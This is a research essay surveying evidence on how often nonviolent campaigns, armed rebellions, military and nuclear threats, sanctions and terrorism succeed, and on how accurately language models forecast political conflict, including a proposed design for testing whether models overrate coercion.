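Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, doubted that Anisin's new categories measure what they are meant to. Anisin classed the 1991–93 campaign in Madagascar as unarmed violence, although newswire reports mention rock-throwing in only 2% of its 147 events. The label "unarmed" also covers petrol bombs and homemade grenades. Large movements are more likely to win, more likely to include some rioters and more likely to attract reporters who write about the rioting, so size could explain why riots and victory are correlated.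 Onken and colleagues quote the sociologist William Gamson, who decided on reflection that violence was "more a symptom of success than a cause".

They also object to adding the nineteenth century, when rebels could often get rifles as good as the government's. Machine guns and later aircraft ended that rough equality, so victories from the 1800s may make armed revolt look more promising than it is now. Anisin (2021), in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, defended treating unarmed violence as a separate category and set out ways it might help a campaign win. Neither side can observe how a movement that rioted would have done without the riots.

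Chenoweth and Schock studied the 106 nonviolent campaigns to see whether it helped to have an organised armed group, as distinct from rioters, fighting at the same time. They found no sign that it did. Campaigns with a simultaneous armed struggle tended to have lower participation, which was associated with a lower chance of success. Their case comparisons suggest that armed groups seriously harmed the Burmese uprising of 1988 and the South African campaign of 1952 to 1961, and had mixed effects in the Philippines in the 1980s.

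Riots complicate a test of forecasters. Throwing petrol bombs is a use of force, so a strict tester might count it as coercion, but NAVCO would usually classify a mass movement with some rioters as nonviolent. If the tester describes such a campaign to a model and asks how likely it is to succeed, the model may reasonably treat the campaign as violent and still be marked down for doing so.

### Movements choose their methods

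Movements are not assigned to violence or nonviolence at random. Onken and colleagues, who are sympathetic to civil resistance, describe this as a weakness that Anisin overlooked. Organisers who expect a large turnout have good reason to choose strikes and marches. A group with too few supporters to paralyse a country with a strike may turn to arms. Nonviolent campaigns would then win more often partly because popular movements had chosen nonviolence.

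Chenoweth and Stephan tried to address this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which method a movement uses but has no other effect on whether it wins. Dworschak points out that their instruments included the government's level of democracy and its national power, both of which could plausibly affect a campaign's success directly. Crabtree and Holbein also call the assumptions implausible and the resulting estimates unstable.

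*A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018), a master's thesis at McGill University, tried a country's fertility rate instead. High fertility tends to go with inequality between men and women, and unequal societies produce fewer nonviolent campaigns. The analysis still found an early advantage of about 33 percentage points for nonviolence after allowing for income, democracy, population and campaign size. But a high birth rate also means a young population, which could affect a revolt in ways unrelated to its methods.

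Cunningham (2023) argues in *Choosing Tactics* that selection matters less than it seems to. If movements always judged their prospects correctly, they would use nonviolence only where it was sure to work. But governments respond unpredictably, so movements must often misjudge their prospects. The more often they do, the closer the record comes to a fair comparison.

### Ethnic minorities

As The World (2021) puts it in an article on this research, a sit-in and a bomb can both close a bridge, but people who are undecided about a movement are likely to see the sit-in as more legitimate. This advantage depends on people seeing the sit-in as peaceful. In *Effective for Whom?*, Manekin and Mitts (2022) argue that ethnic minorities often don't have this advantage, because people associate them with violence however they behave.

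One re-analysis draws partly on NAVCO, combined with data on 220 ethnic groups in 110 countries between 1946 and 2006. Nonviolence was associated with a much better chance of success than violence for majority or dominant groups, but minorities had similarly low success rates with either method.

They also ran experiments in the United States and Israel. Participants read about a protest in which the protesters' identity and tactics varied at random, then rated how violent it was on an 11-point scale. When protesters destroyed property, their identity made no significant difference to the ratings. When protests were peaceful, Americans rated Black protesters about 0.2 points more violent than white ones, and Israelis rated Arab citizens about 0.6 points more violent than white Jewish Israelis. These differences are small, and the experiments cannot show that they determine whether campaigns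 succeed.

Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, found that almost 80% of the observations in the historical data were exact duplicates. The data repeated a campaign's details across rows, so campaigns with more rows carried more weight. Manekin and Mitts had estimated that each step up a scale of ethnic status raised the benefit of nonviolence by five percentage points. When Dollbaum and colleagues gave each campaign one row, the estimate fell to minus one point, with a standard error of four. With a simpler measure, which only compared groups excluded from power with all others, the effect was about half its original size and no longer significant. The experiments held up better, though several results weakened once the replicators adjusted the samples to match the population.

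More recent data suggest a middle position. Bivens and Thurber (2026), in *Resistance is Not Futile*, tracked how the ethnic make-up of campaigns changed over time. Campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups, but minorities still did better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones. A model may therefore be right to give a minority's nonviolent campaign lower odds of success, as long as it also lowers the odds for an armed campaign by the same minority.

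### How long a campaign has lasted

Most successful nonviolent campaigns are short. The "colour revolutions" that removed governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 took a few months at most, while Chad's FROLINAT rebels fought for 24 years before they won. Williamson examined 250 campaigns from 1945 to 2006 and estimated the chance of success in each year of a campaign. For nonviolent campaigns, it fell from about 25% in the first year to about 10% by the tenth, while for armed campaigns it hardly changed. After seven or eight years, the difference between the methods was no longer statistically significant.

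Williamson's explanation is that long campaigns discourage their supporters and reassure the government's soldiers. Every year without a victory gives people a reason to stay at home. Soldiers who have seen their colleagues obey orders during earlier protests expect them to obey again, so they think it safer to stay loyal. Members of the security forces defected at some point in about 47% of nonviolent campaigns, but among longer campaigns with no defections in the first year, only 22% had any later.

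Part of the decline could arise because strong campaigns win early, leaving mostly weak ones still running after ten years. The average chance of success would then fall even if no individual campaign's prospects had changed. Forecasters can use the pattern whatever its cause. Giving a ten-year-old protest movement a 10% chance of success in the coming year is consistent with the record, though it would look far too pessimistic next to the 53% success rate for whole campaigns.

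### Benchmarks for a fair test

The definition of success matters as much as the time limit. Cunningham studied 138 movements for self-determination between 1960 and 2005, such as those of the Québécois and the Berbers of Algeria. Few achieved secession, but many won smaller concessions, such as language rights or a regional parliament. The chance of a concession in any one year was a little over 3.5%. Nonviolence alone more than doubled that chance, and violence alone raised it slightly less. The two effects differ by much less than the uncertainty around either, so the study is stronger evidence that both methods can win concessions than that nonviolence wins more. Once Cunningham allowed for other influences, movements that mixed the two methods did not do significantly better than those that only made demands.

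McClennen, Popovic and Wright (2022), in *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success*, put the success rate of mass nonviolent campaigns since the early twentieth century below 40%, well under NAVCO's figure. They have no obvious motive to understate it, since Popovic directs the Centre for Applied Nonviolent Actions and Strategies.

A tester could defend any of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Nonviolent | Violent | Gap |
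|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns, 1900–2006 (Stephan and Chenoweth) | 53% | 26% | 27 points |
| Campaigns of the 2010s (Chenoweth) | under 34% | 8% | just under 26 points |
| Four types of campaign, from 1800 (Anisin) | 48% | 30% (fully violent) | 18 points |
| Model 8, campaign size left out (Dworschak) | – | – | 26 points |
| Model 8, campaign size held constant (Dworschak) | – | – | 12 points |
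| Concessions on self-determination, per year (Cunningham) | over 7% | slightly lower | small |

Suppose an AI model gives nonviolent campaigns an average 45% chance of success and violent ones 30%, a gap of 15 points. It overrates coercion relative to civil resistance by 12 points if judged against the original NAVCO rates, but by only three points if judged against Anisin's figures. An error of three points could not be distinguished from chance in a test on a few hundred campaigns. The AI model slightly underrates coercion if judged against Model 8 with size held constant.

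The right benchmark depends on the question. The regression estimates try to isolate the effect of the method, so they are relevant when a model is used to advise a movement on what to do. Forecasts about actual campaigns should be judged against the raw outcomes, because they should reflect all the information the model has about each campaign, including how popular it was. The safest test would use named campaigns with a stated deadline and definition of success, then score each forecast against what happened. The tester would still have to decide which campaigns to include, and would need to search carefully for unarmed campaigns that failed with little notice.

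## How often threats, sanctions and force work between states

Most experiments on language models and force, including Payne's simulated nuclear crises, put the model in charge of a country rather than a movement. To judge whether such a model overrates ultimatums, it is fairer to compare its predictions with what happened when real governments threatened, sanctioned or bombed one another. The 26% success rate of armed rebels doesn't measure how often coercion works between states.

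### Compellence and deterrence

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Compellence means threatening an opponent to make it act or give something up, as the United States did in 1962 when it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Deterrence means threatening an opponent to keep it from acting, for example by promising to retaliate if it invades.

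Successful deterrence is hard to count because, when no invasion comes, the threat may have worked or the rival may never have planned to invade. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) points out that some of the most important deterrent threats work without being stated. The two sides may also disagree about whether a threat is meant to deter or compel. American threats against China in the 1950s were deterrence if they were meant to protect Taiwan, but Beijing could see them as an attempt to force China to accept the division of its country.

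Scholars generally expect compellence to be harder than deterrence, because giving in to a demand is humiliating and may invite more demands. Nearly all the success rates below are for compellence, so they are probably too low for a forecast about deterrence.

### Threats of military force

Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a material change from another state and threatened force if it refused. The collection leaves out threats made during a war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. It also leaves out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed and so China was not demanding a change.

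The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses the same data but counts a threat as successful only if the challenger got everything it demanded without using force. By that test, the rate falls to just over 30%. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, and Czechoslovakia complied only after an invasion. Sechser's article counts this as a success, but the book counts it as a failure.

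Neither test counts a threat as successful when the challenger goes on to win by war. In 1990 the United States and its allies demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Saddam Hussein refused, and they drove his army out. Sechser records this as a failed threat followed by a successful use of force. A test should score predictions about threats and wars separately, because a model could correctly predict that the stronger army will win but wrongly predict that the weaker side will back down beforehand.

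Challengers that outspent their targets on the military won full compliance less often (36% of the time) than those that spent less (60%). Reid Pauly reports in *When Do Threats Work*, the introduction to a 2025 book on coercion, that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the estimate.

Pauly's explanation is that a threat has to come with a believable promise to hold back if the target complies. When a powerful state makes its threat more frightening, it also makes that promise harder to believe. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after 1991 and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders came to think that no concession would end the sanctions. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose defiance.

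Threats succeeded 50% of the time when the challenger mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres, and 12.5% of the time when it did not. Governments probably mobilise when they care most about the issue, and the target may already know how much they care, so the display of force may not itself explain the higher success rate.

### The argument over nuclear weapons

Payne's models commanded nuclear arsenals, so it matters whether such arsenals make threats more effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann find that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. The gap is not statistically significant once they control for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, so their evidence suggests that nuclear weapons do not help challengers, but not that they hurt them. They argue that a nuclear strike would often destroy the disputed territory and that few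 demands are worth the international backlash.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found instead that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The pairings come from the International Crisis Behavior data, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in those data contain no coercive threat. For example, the data count the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Americans made no threat against the Soviet Union. Kroenig replied that Sechser's data must be faulty, because they appear to show that military weakness is an advantage in coercion.

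The crisis data may not support Kroenig's conclusion. *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper on research by Fanlo and Sukin, reports that the larger arsenal helps only if a one-warhead lead counts as superiority. The advantage disappears when the analysis is limited to crises in which one side had at least twice as many weapons. Where one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker state deterred the stronger 82% of the time. Fanlo and Sukin think weaker states show more resolve because their survival is often at stake. The 82% is a rough figure because there have been few crises that lopsided.

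Most of the cases on both sides of this argument involve a state that had nuclear weapons but did not threaten to use them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an explicit or tacit nuclear threat. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis (in which both sides got something), and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. The success rate is 30%, but with ten cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The version published in June 2026, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, makes the same central argument, that both camps have paid too little attention to which crises get as far as a nuclear threat.

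### Economic sanctions

A broad embargo can impoverish a country, which is serious enough harm to count as coercion. Lists of sanctions also include mild or symbolic measures that hardly qualify.

The best-known list of sanctions episodes is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which drew on 174 case studies. Hufbauer later extended the count in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* to 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014, of which 76 (34%) succeeded. He counts an episode as a success if the government imposing the sanctions achieved part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially, a standard he calls tolerant.

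Success rates varied widely with the goal of the sanctions and the past relations between the countries. Half of the 46 attempts to win a modest policy change succeeded. Sanctions meant to stop a military adventure succeeded in four of 20 cases, and in none of the ten since 1970. The success rate was 46% between countries that had been on cordial terms and 18% between antagonists. For a model playing a state that sanctions a hostile rival, 18% is a better starting estimate than the overall 34%.

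In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of the list, with 40 claimed successes in 115 cases. He accepted five of the successes, or 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he judged that 18 ended through the direct or indirect use of force, there was no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

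Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed the recount, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two counts differ in large part because Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases in which sanctions helped. Restoring all 18 cases that involved force as successes, while accepting Pape's other objections, would give 23 successes in 115 cases, or 20%.

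Newer studies cover more cases, but researchers still don't agree on how often sanctions succeed. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*, list 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don’t Know About Economic Sanctions*, names five datasets and calls the record "statistical mediocrity". CNAS's earlier commentary, *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), put the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones. Sabatini and Isard (2025) urge governments to develop a way to measure whether their sanctions succeed.

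### Bombing and terrorism

Bombing can coerce by punishment, which makes civilians suffer until their government gives in, or by denial, which destroys the military means of resisting. Pape's 1996 book *Bombing to Win* argued that denial sometimes works and punishment rarely does. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested this in 2001 on attempts to coerce from the air between 1917 and 1999. Success was more likely when the target's forces were vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference, so a single success rate for bombing would hide the difference between the two methods.

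A bombing campaign can be hard to classify as a success or a failure. NATO threatened Serbia over Kosovo in 1998 and bombed it for 78 days in 1999 before Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces. *Standoffs* counts the threat as a failure because it took a war to make Serbia comply, but a study of air power could count the same events as a success. Against a nuclear-armed rival, planners also have to worry about escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) advises American leaders to draw up plans in peacetime that respect geographic boundaries or spare certain dual-use weapons platforms.

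Terrorist groups, like states, try to extract concessions through violence. In 2006 Max Abrahms studied 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. Abrahms argued that governments see no point in making concessions to these groups because they take attacks on civilians as a sign that the attackers want to destroy their society.

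Other researchers who counted smaller gains have found terrorism more effective. Pape reported in 2003 that six of 11 completed suicide-bombing campaigns were followed by significant policy changes in the country attacked. In a 2014 study of African civil wars, Jakana Thomas found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to join negotiations and received more concessions. Joining negotiations is far less than most such groups demand, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Abrahms.

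### Threats that never enter the record

A weak country that expects to lose a confrontation may give way before anyone threatens it, so a list of threats will miss the stronger country's easiest victories. Suppose a powerful state has 100 hypothetical disputes with its neighbours. In 60 of them, the neighbour concedes before any threat. The powerful state makes a threat in the other 40, and 12 of these succeed. The recorded success rate is 30%, although the powerful state got its way in 72 of the 100 disputes. As a real case of this kind, Hufbauer notes that the mere threat of sanctions persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

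Powerful states may also demand more. If a powerful state demands a province and a weaker one demands a few villages, they could succeed equally often even though the powerful state gains far more.

Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger used Sechser's data to make a related argument in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). Since 1945, nuclear-armed states had succeeded with ten of 49 threats and other states with 16 of 69, which are similar rates. None of the 49 threats was against a country with a larger arsenal. But nuclear-armed states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in every 16,000, so nuclear-armed states had about 14 times as many successes per opportunity. Their weapons probably do not explain this whole difference, because countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union also had large armies and interests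 around the world.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states had picked harder fights. About 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% for other challengers. This makes harder fights a less likely explanation, but it does not show how determined each target was. Downes and Glaser argue that targets willing to give way have mostly done so before a crisis reaches a nuclear threat, which leaves the determined ones. Japan in 1945 was different because its leaders did not know the weapon existed and so could not have taken it into account.

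Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Challengers outspent their targets in 78% of Sechser's pairings, and leaders can choose not to make threats they expect to fail. A model in a simulation can threaten anyone at any time. If it chooses its targets less carefully than governments do, its threats should succeed less often than theirs have.

### The case that coercion works

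Some threats have won very large concessions. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. It annexed them the following year, which supports the fear that giving in invites more demands. Finland refused Soviet demands, fought a war and lost territory anyway. In 1994 Haiti's military rulers agreed to give up power while an American invasion force was on its way. Pauly attributes Libya's decision to abandon its nuclear programme in 2003 to American and British pressure combined with careful reassurance. Iran scaled back its own nuclear weapons work that year, after the invasion of Iraq and without such reassurance, though it moved part of the programme underground.

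Force has also defeated unarmed resistance. When Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, people argued with tank crews, took down road signs and kept underground radio stations on the air. The resistance embarrassed the invaders and delayed their plans for a new government. But Soviet forces took the country's leaders to Moscow, where they accepted the presence of the troops, and within a year the reformers had lost control. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia lasted until 1989. That year, China's government used troops to crush the Tiananmen protests, and it is still in power.

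Governments also use force against armed rebels, most of whom lose. The low success rate of violent campaigns therefore partly reflects successful coercion by states. A model that predicts an army will beat an insurgency may be well calibrated.

### Success rates by type of coercion

| Type of coercion | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military threats between states (Sechser) | 210 threats, 1918–2001 | Full compliance, even after some force | 41% |
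| Military threats between states (*Standoffs*) | 242 pairings, 1918–2001 | Full compliance without force | Just over 30% |
| Threats by nuclear-armed states (*Standoffs*) | 49 pairings, 1945–2001 | Full compliance without force | 20% |
| Explicit or tacit nuclear threats (Downes and Glaser) | 10 threats since 1945 | Plausible success, including partial gains | 30% |
| Economic sanctions (Hufbauer) | 224 episodes, 1914–2014 | Aim partly met, with substantial help from sanctions | 34% |
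| Economic sanctions (Pape) | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | Concession won by sanctions without force | 4% |
| Terrorism (Abrahms) | 42 goals of 28 groups | Policy goal achieved | 7% |

The success rates in these rows aren't comparable with one another or with those of campaigns. The demands range from freeing a prisoner to surrendering a country, the definitions of success differ, and governments choose the method to suit the dispute. A 34% success rate for sanctions and 30% for military threats doesn't make sanctions the better choice, because a government may use sanctions where it would never risk a war. A tester who asks a model whether an ultimatum will work has to specify whether compliance after a limited invasion counts as success, since that choice alone changes the benchmark by about ten percentage points.

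## How accurately language models forecast political conflict

In 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket could bet on whether one side in the Ukraine war would control a given town by a given date. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) put 65 of these questions to language models in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to asking models how likely campaigns are to succeed, although the questions concern an invading army and include no unarmed movements.

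If a Polymarket share pays a dollar when Russia captures a town, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The models had to predict the price up to a week ahead. With only background on the question and price data, three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini) put the chance of a Russian capture 2.0 percentage points above the price a week later. When they also had English-language news, a war map and traders' comments, the gap was 3.4 points. The traders also overestimated the chance of capture, by 3.5 points compared with what happened. If the two errors add up, the models overestimated Russia's chances by about 5.5 points without the extra information and seven with it.

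That error favours force, but part of it may come from the test's design. Only three of the 65 questions ended in "yes". Prices in the other markets had to fall to zero eventually, so a model that just repeated the current price would have seemed to overestimate captures. This would also explain why the models showed no such error six hours ahead but a growing one over the following days. It can't explain the extra 1.4 points that came with the news, because the models answered the same questions with and without it. Khandoga and colleagues also ran 46 questions about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. The news did not make those forecasts less accurate, so the problem seems specific to military questions. Even seven points is small next to the 27-point gap in success rates between nonviolent and violent campaigns in the original NAVCO data.

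### Forecasts during the 2026 war with Iran

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news from before each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers they checked at least a week later. The war started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised what happened.

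The models did better on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, than on political ones. On questions about Iran's leadership and about the war crossing a new threshold, they scored 0.67 on average, where 1 is perfect. The score is one minus the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.5. This measure rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% misses by 42 points on average, while one who says 100% misses by 30.

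Two of the questions were about resistance inside Iran: whether the conflict could trigger an internal rebel army, and whether the change of supreme leader could trigger unrest. Both concern whether resistance would start, not whether it would succeed. The word "could" also makes them loose, since almost anything is possible in a war.

The same distinction applies to force, since a model can underestimate the chance of an attack and still overestimate the chance that the attack will work. The day before the strikes began, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to the talks in Geneva and treated the American build-up mainly as a bargaining tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower chance.

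### Tournaments and benchmarks

AI systems have improved very quickly at general forecasting. AFP reported in October 2026 that in September they had finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. But the contest is fairly small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a Cup has about fifty questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, and humans took the top two places in the spring.

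A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

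In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that forecasters see a market price on half of its questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore do well on those questions by copying the price.

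In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that AI agents are now close to human performance. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he is not a neutral observer, but the tournament results also support this view.

None of these results includes a score for political violence or protest. Metaculus drew its spring 2026 questions from 17 categories, including politics, geopolitics and elections, but broke the scores down by question format instead of subject. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones. Only 99 questions went to both teams, so a breakdown by subject would have left a handful of questions in each category.

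### What a good average can hide

Most forecasting benchmarks use some form of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that gives a campaign a 30% chance of success scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the campaign succeeds and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Unlike the measure in the Iran study, the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate, because their best expected score comes from stating the probability they believe.

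An average over hundreds of questions can hide a large error on a few of them. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 500 questions ask whether an armed campaign will win, and an otherwise unbiased model overestimates the chance of victory by 20 percentage points on each. The error adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score on each of those 20 questions, but only 0.0016 to the overall average. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the scores on one leaderboard in October 2025 as 0.101 for GPT-4.5, now an old model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap between those scores is more than twelve times what the bias would add to the average.

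The Ukraine study shows the same thing with real forecasts. Khandoga and colleagues calculate that bias accounted for 2–9% of the models' squared error and the rest was scatter, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Someone interested only in accuracy could ignore a bias that small, but it matters more to an adviser comparing two strategies because, unlike scatter, it doesn't tend to cancel out over many decisions.

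### Forecasts from memory and with evidence

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) also tested forecasts of how violent a conflict will become. GPT-4 and Llama 2, both long out of date, made monthly forecasts between 2020 and 2024 of whether a country's conflict would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or give way to peace, and estimated the number of deaths. In one condition the models relied only on what they had learned in training, and in the other they received a news summary, measures of how hostile the coverage was, and weekly death counts for the previous three months.

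GPT-4 chose labels no more accurately with the evidence than without it. The table also gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all four labels equally, so a model can't do well just by repeating the most common one.

| Country | Accuracy, memory | Accuracy, evidence | Macro-F1, memory | Macro-F1, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 27% | 27% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sudan | 75% | 73% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
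| Somalia | 17% | 14% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Israel | 41% | 38% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Iran | 47% | 34% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time for Sudan because the country's situation rarely changed category. Its other scores there match those of a model that gave the same label every month. When given evidence, GPT-4 began to vary its answers, which improved its macro-F1 and slightly lowered its accuracy.

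Some of the other figures are doubtful. Every score for Ethiopia is the same with and without evidence, although the paper's discussion section reports an improvement, and GPT-4's scores for Israel with evidence match Llama 2's without it to four decimal places. These matches look like copying errors. That leaves three countries with usable results. Evidence cut the average error in GPT-4's death counts for Iran from 176 to 97, but the error grew a little for Sudan and Somalia. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, later extended the work to 22 countries and found that Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from the least-covered countries.

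A forecaster also has to read the evidence correctly. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave models written descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon and asked them to put each event in one of six categories, including battles, protests, riots and violence against civilians. They compared the answers with the categories assigned by ACLED, a project whose staff record political violence and protest around the world. Four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) matched ACLED's category 62–79% of the time. Two models the researchers had trained further on 81,104 African events matched it 94–97% of the time.

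Gemma labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Changing a few words to make an actor sound less legitimate reversed as many as two thirds of a model's answers in Cameroon. The models made almost no mistakes with protests, so even small models can apparently distinguish protests from battles. The study did not test forecasting, and all four open models are far weaker than the systems now winning forecasting tournaments. Still, a model that mistakes a rebel attack on an army post for a massacre of villagers might well misjudge the rebels' support, and therefore their chances of success.

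### How a direct test could work

A direct test would start with pairs of real campaigns, one violent and one nonviolent, that had the same kind of goal and faced similar governments at about the same time. Otherwise a model could look biased towards coercion when it was only bad at forecasting, for example, secession campaigns. The pairs should match on conditions from before the campaigns began, not on crowd size, which the choice of method may affect.

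The testers would then describe each campaign as it stood on a fixed date, say six months after its first large action, using only sources from before that date. NAVCO's peak year would be a bad choice, since nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. The descriptions would leave out names. One might read, "Opposition groups in a country of 20 million, under the same ruling party for 15 years, have held weekly marches and two general strikes. Police have killed about 40 people, and the army has stayed in its barracks." The testers would ask the model how likely the campaign is to remove the government within 12 months.

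Testers should ask each model every question perhaps 20 times, in fresh conversations, and average the results. Half of the time, they should reverse the question and ask for the chance that the government survives, so that they don't mistake an effect of the wording for the model's assessment of force. When Khandoga and colleagues tried a similar reversal, asking whether Russia would *fail* to take a town, one model's contradictory answers went in one direction 47 times as often as in the other.

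Here is how the results might look for one model, with invented figures throughout:

| | Violent campaigns | Nonviolent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance | 22% | 36% |
| Share that succeeded | 10% | 34% |
| Bias | +12 points | +2 points |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score from always stating the success rate | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The main result is a ten-point difference between the two biases in favour of coercion. The Brier scores alone would mislead. They make the model look twice as good at forecasting violent campaigns, but those are easier to score well on because they nearly always fail. Compared with always forecasting the success rate, the model does worse on violent campaigns and better on nonviolent ones. The testers would also check calibration separately for each method by sorting the forecasts into bands.

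A general forecasting rule could produce this kind of bias without any opinion about force. Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for most questions, but if it led a model to halve every campaign's estimated chance of success, the estimate would fall from 53% to 26.5% for nonviolent campaigns and from 26% to 13% for violent ones. The model would then underestimate nonviolent campaigns by 13.5 points more than violent ones. A model that hedged by moving every estimate halfway towards 50% would produce the same relative bias, because it too would halve the gap between the two methods.

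To rule this out, the testers could add two groups of control questions from unrelated fields, such as business or sport, in which about 26% and 53% of comparable past cases had turned out "yes". If the model's forecasts for these two groups were too close together by the same amount as its forecasts for campaigns, the error would lie in how it forecasts generally. A bias that appeared only for campaigns would be better evidence that the model overrates coercion.

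### Outcomes and success rates the model already knows

Removing names will not always hide a campaign's identity. Any recent model could identify an island country whose president declared himself the winner of an election and then faced a rally of two million people. Testers could ask the model to guess which campaign each description refers to, and then separately analyse the campaigns it identifies correctly. They could also tell it to ignore information from its training data, but Li and colleagues cite research showing that such instructions don't reliably work.

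The Ukraine study gives some idea of how much this matters. Besides the other three models, Khandoga and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data extended past the dates when the bets were settled. Without the news, it overestimated captures by only 0.35 points, compared with an average of 2.0 for the others. Some of the improvement may be because it is a newer model. But testing only this model would have revealed hardly any bias.

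Campaigns that are still under way avoid the problem, because nobody knows how they will end. Testers would date each forecast and wait for the outcome. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already does something similar with political events, publishing probabilities and reasoning from three AI systems alongside those of experts. Past outcomes are much easier to collect. For LSE's *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail?* (2025), a blogger had ChatGPT search Wikipedia and news agencies to compile a table of recent youth protests and whether they had won. Such a table is useful for research, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT can predict which protests will win.

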